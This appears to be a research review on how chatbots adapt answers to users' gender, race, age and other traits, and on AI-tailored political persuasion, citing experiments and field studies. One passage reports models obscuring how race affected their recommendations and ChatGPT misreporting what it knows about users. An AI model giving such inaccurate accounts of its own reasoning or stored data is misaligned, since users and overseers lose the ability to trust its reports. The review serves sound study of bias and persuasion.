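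Descriptions also made Gemini's code harder to maintain. The maintainability index, a score based on the code's length and complexity, averaged 75.6 without a description and was lower with each of the 18 developer descriptions. The drop was largest, at almost ten points, for a Spanish woman with one year of experience. By the researchers' own thresholds, the effects were medium or large for all nine junior developers, although the paper's abstract calls the effects on maintainability negligible. GPT-OSS showed no significant differences.

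A lower index may not disadvantage the user. Gupta and colleagues note that text in the user's native language may lengthen the code and so lower the index. A junior developer might also find longer, more explicit code easier to follow. Automated checks of coding style and security showed no meaningful disadvantage for any group.

The most visible effect was on the surrounding text. Although the prompts were in English, Gemini used greetings such as "Olá" or "Namaste" in about 65% of its responses and wrote at least four words in another language in about a third. Many users would find a greeting harmless, but a Brazilian developer in an English-speaking team might not want Portuguese comments in shared code. GPT-OSS mentioned nationality in 70% of its reasoning traces but in only 17% of its final responses, so someone reading only the response would miss most of these mentions.

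The results probably overstate how much personal information appears in ordinary coding sessions, because the researchers compared five prompt formats and used the one that produced the most references to the user's background.

### Universities and neighbourhoods

It matters whether users want recommendations that take their identity into account. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven models about 120,000 requests to recommend American universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests included the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others referred to an interest or organisation associated with a racial group, were written in a dialect, or gave no indication of race.

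The researchers measured how closely the recommendations R matched a racial group g by using official population data:

mean share(R, g) = (1 / |R|) × Σ (members of g in r / all people in r)

The sum is over each recommended place r. Replacing a single recommendation can raise the mean share substantially. For example, if a model suggests five universities where 6% of students are Black, and then replaces one with a historically Black university where the share is 80%, the mean rises from 6% to 20.8%.

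When users stated their race, models recommended places with more people of that race, except for white users, whose recommendations hardly changed. Indirect references to race had a smaller but consistently significant effect, while dialect alone had little or no effect. When users left race out, the demographic mix of the recommendations was close to what white users received, so the recommendations were not neutral.

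A Black student who asks a model to keep their race in mind when suggesting universities may well want it to include historically Black ones. The same suggestions are harder to justify for a student who only mentioned volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities. This second student may belong to another group, or may not want race to affect the choice.

Adaptation can be too narrow even when users want it. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while those that Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained more than half. The models' explanations also included stereotypes, such as emphasising science and technology programmes for Asian students and agricultural ones for Black students.

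Users could ask whether race had influenced the recommendations, but Kantharuban and colleagues found that the models' answers tended to obscure its effect. An honest answer would let users who didn't want this kind of adaptation ask for a broader list. Direct questions also rarely revealed what a model had inferred about a user.

### Salary negotiations

Advice about pay has no single correct answer either, but equally qualified candidates for the same job have a strong claim to the same salary target. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), an early test of ChatGPT, showed that the recommended figures could be arbitrary. The average recommendation was $101,000 for users from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and $95,000 for users from the University of Washington. The average for users from Hogwarts, the fictional school in *Harry Potter*, was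 also $95,000.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested whether a user's gender affected AI advice. The study collected 86,000 responses and kept qualifications, occupation and job context the same for women and men. In the first 6,000, users stated their gender and asked open-ended questions. Recommendations to men were $2,408 higher on average.

The other 80,000 responses came from four newer models, with gender indicated only by first names and pronouns. Every model recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The researchers caution against relying on the combined average of $5,820, because it depends heavily on how much weight each model gets.

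These gaps are much larger than the salary differences that Kearney and colleagues found with real chat histories, so tests with clear gender cues may exaggerate the differences in ordinary use.

The models also ranked 25 employment terms that a candidate might negotiate. They put remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and company shares, relocation assistance and severance pay higher for men. The differences were significant for all terms except wellness programmes, and the largest was for remote work, with an odds ratio of 2.32. At that ratio, a model that placed remote work among its top priorities for 50% of men would do so for about 70% of women.

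To check whether the pattern matched traditional gender roles, the researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with breadwinners or caregivers. The terms people associated with caregivers were generally those that models ranked higher for women, with an absolute correlation of 0.71.

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the models correctly predict what women and men want on average. They also argue that advice based on these averages could reinforce the conditions that produced those preferences.

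The objection is partly reasonable for the ranking, because the prompt gives so little information that the model has to guess. But the model could give everyone the same list or ask each user what matters to them, and either would avoid steering a childless woman towards parental leave. The objection is much weaker for salary, because a preference for flexible hours is no reason to accept less money for the same job. The experiment did not test whether people follow the advice, so the effect of the advice on pay is unknown.

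### Financial advice in India

In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) had GPT-4o give financial advice to invented Indian users and estimate their wealth, income and savings before and after they followed it. The model had even less information for these estimates than in a salary negotiation, where the job provides some basis for a figure. The 31,734 responses answered the same basic request, but the user's gender, caste, education, employment, location and age varied.

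The table shows the mean and median of GPT-4o's estimates of users' total resources after following the advice, in thousands of rupees.

| Information in the profiles | Mean, women | Mean, men | Gap | Median, women | Median, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, no caste or district | 263.6 | 386.9 | 46.8% | 100 | 120 | 20.0% |
| Gender and district | 70.2 | 75.7 | 7.9% | 65 | 75 | 15.4% |
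| Gender and caste | 199.2 | 297.7 | 49.4% | 78 | 90 | 15.4% |

The mean gaps in the first and third rows are much larger than the median gaps because a few very high estimates dominate the averages. Before any advice, GPT-4o's wealth estimates in the first set averaged about 700,000 rupees for 70-year-olds, compared with 14,000 for 25-year-olds.

Mahajan suggests that GPT-4o relied less on gender when the profile included the user's district. However, the profiles with districts were all for 25-year-olds, while the others covered ages 18 to 70. The mean gap may be smaller only because the profiles with districts left out older users with very high estimated wealth. The median gap fell much less, from 20.0% to 15.4%.

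Caste had a separate effect. GPT-4o's estimates after the advice were about 73,000 rupees lower for users from Other Backward Classes than for users in the General category, which covers people outside the groups eligible for caste-based protections. They were about 113,000 to 114,000 rupees lower for users from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. Estimates for users with no stated caste were close to those for the General category.

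The people are invented, so the estimates can't be right or wrong for any individual. Across Indian states, the estimates do track real differences in income per person, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. A lower estimate for a woman could likewise reflect real inequality. It becomes a problem when the model's advice about her money is based on that estimate, particularly if she could have been asked how much she has.

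Evidence that men and women receive different advice is mixed. According to a language model's comparison of matched responses, men more often received suggestions about investing, starting a business and building wealth, while women more often received suggestions about emergency savings, community groups and working from home. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of the model's judgments in a sample of 200. However, a keyword count showed little difference in the topics covered.

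Matched responses for women and men also had an average text similarity of 0.44, where 1 means identical wording, but ordinary variation between answers could explain the differences.

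## How large the differences are in real use

Born and colleagues, who signalled gender with names and pronouns, found much larger salary gaps than Kearney and colleagues did with real chat histories. The two teams used different models and questions, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the identity cue. Two large experiments from 2026 tested this directly by giving the same models the same questions and changing only how the models received information about the user.

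### One identity, six cues

Weeber and colleagues gave each of their ten personas only one attribute, either a gender (male, female or non-binary), a race or ethnicity (Black, Asian, Hispanic or White) or an age group (18 to 34, 35 to 54, or 55 and over). The experiment therefore couldn't show how a Black woman's answers differ from a Black man's.

The attribute reached the model through one of six cues. Four were a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) or the user's message. The other two were chat histories, one from a real person in the group and one that a language model had written in character.

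The questions covered eight tasks, including medical advice, salaries, fact-checking health claims and judging whether a Reddit poster had behaved badly. With three attributes, this gave 24 comparisons between groups for each cue.

The answers under any two of the cues had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.96, mostly because the questions were the same. A model that recommends a doctor for chest pain but not for a paper cut will do so under every cue. The correlation will stay high even if one of the cues produces a three-point gap between women and men, so it doesn't show that the cues are interchangeable.

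The comparisons between groups were much less consistent. Only 1 of the 24 showed a significant difference when the cue was a name in the system prompt, compared with 20 when it was an explicit statement in the user's message and 9 when it was a real chat history. Another cue led to exactly the same conclusion about which groups differed for only two of those nine comparisons.

Cues could reverse the direction of a difference. When users stated their age, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older people and told them to seek medical care over ten percentage points more often. With real histories, Kearney and colleagues had found that models recommended lower salaries for older users and told them to seek care less often.

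Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats an explicit statement as a request to use the information, even when it is irrelevant to the question. That is a reasonable reading when someone mentions their age for no other apparent reason. They also suspect that text in the user's message has more influence than the system prompt because it comes later, although they cite another study that found more bias with system prompts.

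### Gaps that change direction

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* measured the effect of the cue more directly, by subtracting the model's answer to each question without a cue from its answer with one. The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, and compared Black with White users and women with men.

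These changes agreed much less than the raw answers in the other experiment. For Black users, the changes produced by names and explicit labels correlated at about 0.84 on average, while those produced by dialect correlated with the others at only about 0.49. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers subtracted the same no-cue answers each time, so any chance variation in those answers appears in both sets of changes.

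The type of cue mattered more than the group. Changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 under the same cue, while changes for the same group under different cues correlated at about 0.66.

The direction of the gaps depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Cues also favoured opposite genders in eight of the nine combinations. A test with a single cue would have given a different direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, because the race cues that differed from it most often, dialect and chat history, are closer to ordinary use than an explicit label.

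One reason for the disagreement is that the models often failed to recognise the group. The table shows how often each model identified the user as Black when the prompt contained a cue associated with Black Americans.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
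| Chat history | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

Dialect had its largest effects on OLMo 2, the model that never inferred that users writing in it were Black. The dialect raised positive answers or recommended amounts by 8% in one task and lowered them by 8% in another. The model was apparently reacting to the wording itself. Reading difficulty also varied a lot between cues, and it predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. Some of the apparent racial gap in such tests may therefore be a response to shorter sentences or simpler words.

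### User names in real ChatGPT requests

Both experiments used requests that researchers had chosen or written. The first large measurement on requests to a deployed chatbot was OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), the full study behind the Ashley and Anthony example. The paper defines first-person fairness as fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Most earlier research had studied fairness towards people whom an AI system evaluates, such as job applicants.

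The researchers used 1.1 million English requests from ChatGPT Plus subscribers, sent in late 2023 and early 2024. A language model sorted them into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, and the researchers added a random sample of all requests. They then had six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, generate new answers to each user's first message under different assigned first names.

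GPT-4o judged pairs of answers, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, without being told which was which. It had to decide whether a harmful stereotype would result from giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, from the reverse, or from neither. In earlier trials, when it was told which name had produced which answer, GPT-4o called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after the researchers swapped the names.

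Random variation can produce a stereotyped pair even when names have no effect. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs that went against the stereotype:

net rate = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair reverses it)

In the example of projects in "ECE", suppose answers are about early childhood education with probability p for women's names and q for men's names, and are otherwise about engineering. A random pair of answers, one for a woman's name and one for a man's, fits the stereotype with probability p(1 − q) and reverses it with probability q(1 − p). The net rate is the difference, which simplifies to p − q. If both probabilities are 50%, a quarter of pairs fit the stereotype and a quarter reverse it, so the net rate is zero. If p is 60% and q is 40%, the net rate is 20%.

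For gender, the net rate on random requests was below 0.1% for every model except possibly GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which the paper's statements conflict. Requests to write a story had the highest rates, since they leave the model the most freedom. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% on stories, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of answers, including accuracy and clarity.

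On 19 sets of requests, most of them tasks chosen because they showed bias, four models had rates 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning than in their finished versions. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for preferred answers. Before this stage, for example, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" by telling "Melissa" that it was a ratio of adults to infants and "Anthony" that it had to do with genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

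### What the ChatGPT study leaves out

A first name is a weak cue, and the researchers removed the small share of requests and answers that implied the user's gender or race. This kept other cues from affecting the comparison, but it excluded the explicit statements that had the strongest effects in Weeber and colleagues' experiment. Because the researchers tested every name on the same requests, the method also cannot detect differences caused by how groups write or what they ask about.

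Harm rates for GPT-4o mini were about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's system message for custom instructions described the user's profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests.

The judge, GPT-4o, was also less reliable for race than for gender. On samples of public requests, its ratings of gender stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating. For race, the correlation was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. Harm rates were generally lower for race than for gender, but the low correlation for Hispanic names makes the finding for that group weak evidence. Replacing GPT-4o with models from Meta or Anthropic did not substantially improve agreement overall.

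OpenAI still uses a version of this test. It tested GPT-5.6, released in 2026, on over 600 requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. A simulated user first gave a name, and GPT-4o again judged the answers. OpenAI considers these requests about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the rate in normal use.

That estimate is less direct than the 2024 measurement. It assumes that requests that caused problems for GPT-4o mini are also about ten times as likely to cause problems for GPT-5.6. The test could miss any stereotypes the new model produces in other situations.

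### A rare error at large scale

Even a net rate of 0.1% can amount to many pairs when a chatbot is widely used. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion requests a day and has the user's first name in 15% of them, roughly the share of chats in which ChatGPT had it in 2024. If half of these 150 million requests come from women and half from men, they make 75 million pairs. At a net rate of 0.1%, pairs that fit a harmful stereotype would outnumber pairs that reverse it by 75,000 a day.

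Individual users are unlikely to notice these differences because they see only their own answer. A woman who receives ideas for early childhood education cannot know that a man would have been more likely to receive engineering projects.

Small tests would probably miss the problem too. If 200 women and 200 men each ask one question, the answers they get form 200 separate pairs. If one pair in a thousand is stereotyped, the chance of finding none is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. Finding at least one with 95% probability takes about 3,000 pairs, and a single case could still be a coincidence. In OpenAI's data, pairs that reversed the stereotype were about a tenth as common as pairs that fitted it. At that ratio, it takes roughly 5,000 pairs for a net rate of 0.1% to reach two standard errors.

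The average also doesn't show which kinds of requests the errors occur in. Suppose that stories make up 2% of requests and have a net rate of 1%, while all other requests have a rate of 0.01%. The overall rate would be about 0.03%, but people who ask for stories would face a rate 100 times as high as everyone else's.

### Asking people to question their own chatbots

OpenAI could replay a million private requests because it runs ChatGPT, but outsiders usually can't. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that platforms keep their user data in proprietary systems, which makes independent audits difficult. That study relied on data donated by ChatGPT users.

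For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States in April and May 2025, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The participants turned personalisation on, pasted 13 set questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers. A separate survey asked 1,200 people when they would want a chatbot to personalise its answers.

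In the survey, 66% wanted a personalised answer about what to cook for dinner, but only 21% wanted one when asking for a simple Python function. People were more interested in personalisation for travel and employment than for technology and law.

To compare these wishes with what chatbots do, the researchers asked for five recommendations on each of seven subjects. They calculated a score from the five most common recommendations across all users:

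personalisation = 1 − average share of users who received each of the five

The score would be 0 if every user received the same five films. By this measure, both chatbots usually personalised more than people wanted, except on cuisines and dating apps. But the score also rises when a chatbot picks films at random, so a high score is weak evidence that the chatbot used information about the person.

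ChatGPT recommended both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who received an answer about cuisines. It suggested Ethiopian food to four people, Chinese to three and Vietnamese to one.

### Few differences between groups

The researchers registered 22 hypotheses about differences by race or gender before they analysed the answers. For each, they measured how far the recommendations to the two groups differed, then shuffled people between the groups 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a difference as large. Most differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

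Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to women and men. Gemini also gave them significantly different recommendations for credit cards and neighbourhoods. The cards it suggested to women had slightly lower annual fees, and the neighbourhoods had slightly lower incomes. A lower fee may be an advantage, but US law prohibits advertisers from targeting credit or housing offers by gender. Wang and colleagues note that it is unclear how such rules apply to chatbots.

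Film recommendations varied little between groups, although people in the survey wanted their gender taken into account for 37% of film requests. Some of the adaptation was poorly targeted. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app mainly for queer men, to 60 participants, only two of whom identified as queer men.

The field study could detect only fairly large gaps. For example, if a chatbot recommends a film to about half its users, the difference in recommendation rates between 200 women and 200 men has a standard error of five percentage points, so a true gap of five points would usually go undetected. The results therefore rule out the very large differences that some simulations produce, but not small ones.

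### Simulated users and real ones

To compare the two methods, the researchers sent the same questions to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with artificial cues. One cue was the "keep in mind" instruction from Kantharuban and colleagues' experiment, followed by the user's race or gender. With this cue, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to 100% of Black users and 6% of White users. It recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no men, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98% of men and no women. Gemini made almost identical recommendations.

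In the field study, only one of the 400 ChatGPT users received a recommendation for *Black Panther*, although 200 of them were Black.

The simulation shows how a model can behave when a prompt such as "Keep in mind that I am Black" states the user's race and asks the model to use it. The field study measured what a typical user received without such a prompt. Many of the real users may never have mentioned their race to ChatGPT, and 40% of them had no saved memories. A user who does state their race this way may well get the stereotyped list.

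The field result is also from early 2025, when ChatGPT relied mainly on a list of saved memories. Participants used GPT-4o mini, a small model. Current assistants draw on more sources of personal data, but without a newer field study, it is unclear whether this has increased group differences.

### Stereotyped or generic

Users who let a chatbot use their race or gender may get stereotyped answers, but those who don't may get answers written for someone else. Wang and colleagues call this the personalization double bind, adapting a concept from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. They describe stereotyped answers as direct discrimination, because the user's group causes the different treatment. Generic answers can discriminate indirectly, because the same answer serves some groups worse than others.

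The survey suggests that Black people and women feel this conflict more strongly. The table shows the share of questions for which participants wanted their race or gender taken into account, and their average worry on a scale from 0 to 10. The first two columns concern race and the last two concern gender.

| | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the attribute used | 16.7% | 11.1% | 23.0% | 19.9% |
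| Worry about stereotyped answers | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Worry about generic answers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The survey's wording may have raised the figures in the last row. Before the question about generic answers, participants read that internet users tend to be more educated, wealthy, and Asian or White, and that default answers might target this "mainstream user". The question about stereotypes had no such introduction. Black participants in particular may have reported more worry after reading the introduction.

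In the field study, generic recommendations were much easier to see than stereotyped ones. Nearly everyone got Italian and Mexican food, and few recommendations varied by race. The films that GPT-4o mini chose for users with an explicit label do show stereotyping.

Users sometimes have a middle option. Someone who likes Ethiopian food can tell the chatbot that without mentioning their race. This gives the model better evidence than a group label would, but users have to know what they want, so it helps less when they are looking for something new.

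The four groups had different worries but made similar choices about settings. More than half of each group would turn on each of the four kinds of personalisation in the survey, including the use of chat history. Privacy was the most common objection in every group, ahead of stereotyping. A company that tracked only how many people enabled personalisation would not learn that Black users and women worry more about the results.

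### What users know about their settings

Users can avoid some unwanted personalisation by editing what a chatbot stores, but only if they know it stores anything. In the field study, 68% of ChatGPT users did not know about its memory feature. Even among those who had saved memories, 55% did not know about it. After looking at their memories, 23% wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might.

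At that point, 91% still planned to use memory. By the end of the study, after seeing the chatbot's answers, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. For Gemini, which used search history instead of saved memories, the figures fell from 92% to 27%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people learn more from experiencing personalisation than from reading about it. ChatGPT users were told at the start that they would later learn how to turn memory off, which may have contributed to the drop.

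Asking the chatbot what information it has about a user is also unreliable. The researchers tested this with the user's name, which is easy to check. Of 251 participants who had entered their name in ChatGPT's settings, 39% were told that it did not know their name. Of the 149 who had not entered one, 24% were given a name anyway, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong. If a chatbot cannot reliably report a name, its account of how race or gender affected an answer deserves little trust.

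Written instructions also have limits. When asked to tell a chatbot what it should personalise, 22% of survey participants excluded work topics, while 9% wanted personalisation only for work. Others gave instructions that a model could hardly follow, such as to personalise "where a unique response is required". Participants' general rules also did not always match their choices about individual questions.

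Awareness may have improved since 2025, but there is little later evidence. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in software development, 15 of 20 participants knew that information could carry over between chats, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. People who take part in a software study probably know more about such features than most users.

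*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates in real ChatGPT logs and found that users had asked for only 4.64% of them. ChatGPT had extracted the rest from conversations automatically, and these shares did not differ significantly between demographic groups. ChatGPT can therefore build a profile that affects later answers even if the user never asks it to remember anything.

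## Text tailored to persuade particular audiences

A profile that helps a chatbot answer its user could also help someone else persuade that user. Microtargeting means using data about people to write a different persuasive message for each person or small group. For example, a candidate who wants to raise fuel tax could tell commuters that the money will repair roads and parents that it will pay for cleaner school buses. A language model can write thousands of such messages at almost no cost. The commuters won't see what the parents received, and the candidate's opponents may see neither message.

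Worries about this practice predate chatbots. In 2016 the consulting company Cambridge Analytica claimed to have swayed voters by exploiting psychological traits it had inferred from their online behaviour. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) note in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that the company's real influence is hard to establish and that it most likely exaggerated. Microtargeting differs from a chatbot's excessive agreement with its user because the sender wants to change the reader's opinion, not echo it.

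### Separating the effect of tailoring

Suppose people who have a personalised conversation with a chatbot are then ten points more in favour of a fuel tax, on a 100-point scale, than people who had no conversation. Some of that difference comes from reading a competent argument, some from the exchange of replies, and perhaps some from the personal data. To measure the effect of the data, researchers have to compare the personalised conversation with one in which the same model is given no data about the person beforehand. A comparison with no message or with a human opponent mixes that effect with others.

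Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose half the voters are commuters and half are parents, and the two promises raise support for the tax by these numbers of points:

| Promise | Commuters | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Road repairs | 8 | 6 |
| Cleaner school buses | 5 | 7 |

If everybody gets the same message, road repairs works better, with an average of 7 points. If each group gets the message that suits it, the average is 7.5. In general, if s_g is group g's share of the audience and e(g, m) is the effect of message m on that group, the most that tailoring can add is

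gain = Σ_g s_g maxₘ e(g, m) − maxₘ Σ_g s_g e(g, m)

Tailoring raises the average by only half a point here, even though the groups favour different promises. Bad tailoring can lower it by more than that. If the sender confuses the two groups, the average drops to 5.5, which is 1.5 points lower than if everyone received the message about roads.

### Personality-matched adverts

Simchon and colleagues ran four studies in the UK, with between 440 and 804 participants each. Participants rated how persuasive they found ten political adverts, from 1 to 5, and answered questions about their openness to new experiences. Two studies used real Facebook adverts. For the other two, GPT-3 or ChatGPT rewrote adverts in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it.

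The researchers then tested whether participants rated an advert lower the further its style was from their own personality. For the original adverts, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08. For ChatGPT's versions the drop was 0.03, and for GPT-3's it was 0.01, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

These effects are small, but Simchon and colleagues argue that they could matter in a close election. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. They count a person as persuaded if that person's rating of the advert rises above the middle of the scale. The studies did not measure whether anybody changed their mind about an issue or a vote, and such ratings are only moderately correlated with attitudes.

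The studies with AI-written adverts also had no generic version for comparison. Well-matched adverts did better than badly matched ones, but the fuel tax example shows that this can happen even when tailoring adds almost nothing to a good general message.

### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

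In the best-known result, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% compared with human opponents who had no personal data. The figure therefore combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. A 2024 working paper by the same team, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, reported 81.7%, also relative to human opponents. Later papers sometimes describe the result differently. For example, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) lists the experiment among those in which tailored text beat generic text.

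An 81% rise in odds corresponds to a smaller rise in probability. If half of the people who debated a human would reach a given level of agreement, about 64% would reach it after debating GPT-4 with access to their personal data.

GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.9% over the same human baseline, which was not statistically significant. Dividing the odds ratio with personal data by the one without it (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49) shows that the data raised the odds by about 49%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as significant, with a P value of 0.04. Their *Author Correction* (2026) attributed that value to a calculation error and changed it to 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%.

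The experiment therefore leaves open whether tailoring helped a great deal or not at all. Salvi and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to the small number of debates per condition. They would have needed more than twice as many to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 49%.

The debate format may matter too. Participants on average moved further towards the side they had argued for in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data. Part of the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data may be that it prevented this shift, which would not occur in someone who only reads a campaign message.

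### Tests against a generic message

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored messages with generic ones. First, 8,587 Americans reported ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a 200-word argument that GPT-4 had written for a position on one of four issues, while a control group read nothing. The argument was generic, tailored to between one and nine of the participant's attributes, or tailored to attributes the participant didn't have.

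The table shows how many percentage points each message added to support for the position, compared with the control group. The averages give more weight to more precise estimates.

| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Tailored to wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
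| Average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. On China and NATO, they did worse by a statistically significant margin. Tailoring appeared to help only on digital privacy, and there the messages with the wrong attributes did just as well, so the personal data can't explain the gain. Using more attributes made no clear difference, and no single attribute worked better than the others.

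Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have wrong beliefs about what members of a group think. Or it may know a group's average opinion but treat all members as if they held it, which would make its messages sound stereotyped. The experiments on sociodemographic prompting found both faults in models that imitate groups.

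The result does not prove that tailoring cannot work. The researchers Teeny and Matz objected to reading it that way, and *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) agrees with them. The original study had tested one model and one way of prompting it. Matz and colleagues had obtained better results with ChatGPT messages that matched people's psychological profiles.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested tailoring and conversation in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to move each person away from their starting position with a generic message, a tailored message, a six-turn debate, or a six-turn interview that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change.

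The researchers had expected the effects to increase in that order. Instead, all four approaches shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The design could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so the study may have missed a smaller benefit.

An analysis of the messages found that GPT-4's tailored and generic texts differed in presentation but made largely the same main arguments, which may be one reason for the result.

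### Tailoring compared with other influences

The largest experiments found a small benefit from tailoring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They tested three ways of using personal data: putting a participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuning models on conversations with personal data, and giving the data to a reward model that chose between possible replies.

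Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion (95% confidence interval: 0.22 to 0.64). No single method added more than one point. The table compares this effect with other influences on persuasion in the same study.

| Change | Added shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
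| Asking for facts and evidence instead of using a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model for persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

The rows come from different comparisons, so they can't simply be added together. The reward model also helped much less with commercial models, adding about 0.6 points on average. Still, every other change in the table had a larger effect than personal data. The prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

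A gain of 0.43 points is an average on a 100-point scale, not the share of people who changed their minds. Everyone may have moved by less than half a point, or one person in a hundred may have moved by 43. The experiment may understate the value of adapting to a person, because even a model without a profile can respond to the concerns people reveal in conversation. The 0.43 points measure only what the extra data added to that.

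Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. This finding is compatible with Argyle and colleagues' result, despite the apparent conflict. On a shift of about 3 points, the same proportional increase would add only 1.2 to 1.6 points, which Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed with their design.

### Live adverts on Meta's platforms

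In one of two studies in *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to choose between personality-tailored adverts written by AI and by humans. Participants chose the AI's adverts 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie. This shows that a model can tailor an advert about as well as a person can, but not whether tailoring is worthwhile. Opinions given in a survey also may not predict what people do when an advert appears in their feed.

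In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) advertised a newspaper's travel article to people in the UK on Meta's platforms. For each of four audiences, they compared an image without text, a generic text and three tailored texts. The tailored texts used a tone, a theme or details from the article that a model selected to suit the audience. The table shows the share of people reached who interacted with the advert, for example by liking or sharing it, and the cost per interaction.

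| Advert | Women | Men | Aged 18–24 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 26%, €0.12 | 21%, €0.12 | 24%, €0.14 | 13%, €0.17 |
| Generic text | 21%, €0.14 | 22%, €0.12 | 20%, €0.13 | 19%, €0.15 |
| Tailored texts (range) | 25–27%, €0.12 | 20–24%, €0.11–0.14 | 21–26%, €0.10–0.13 | 14–20%, €0.14–0.16 |

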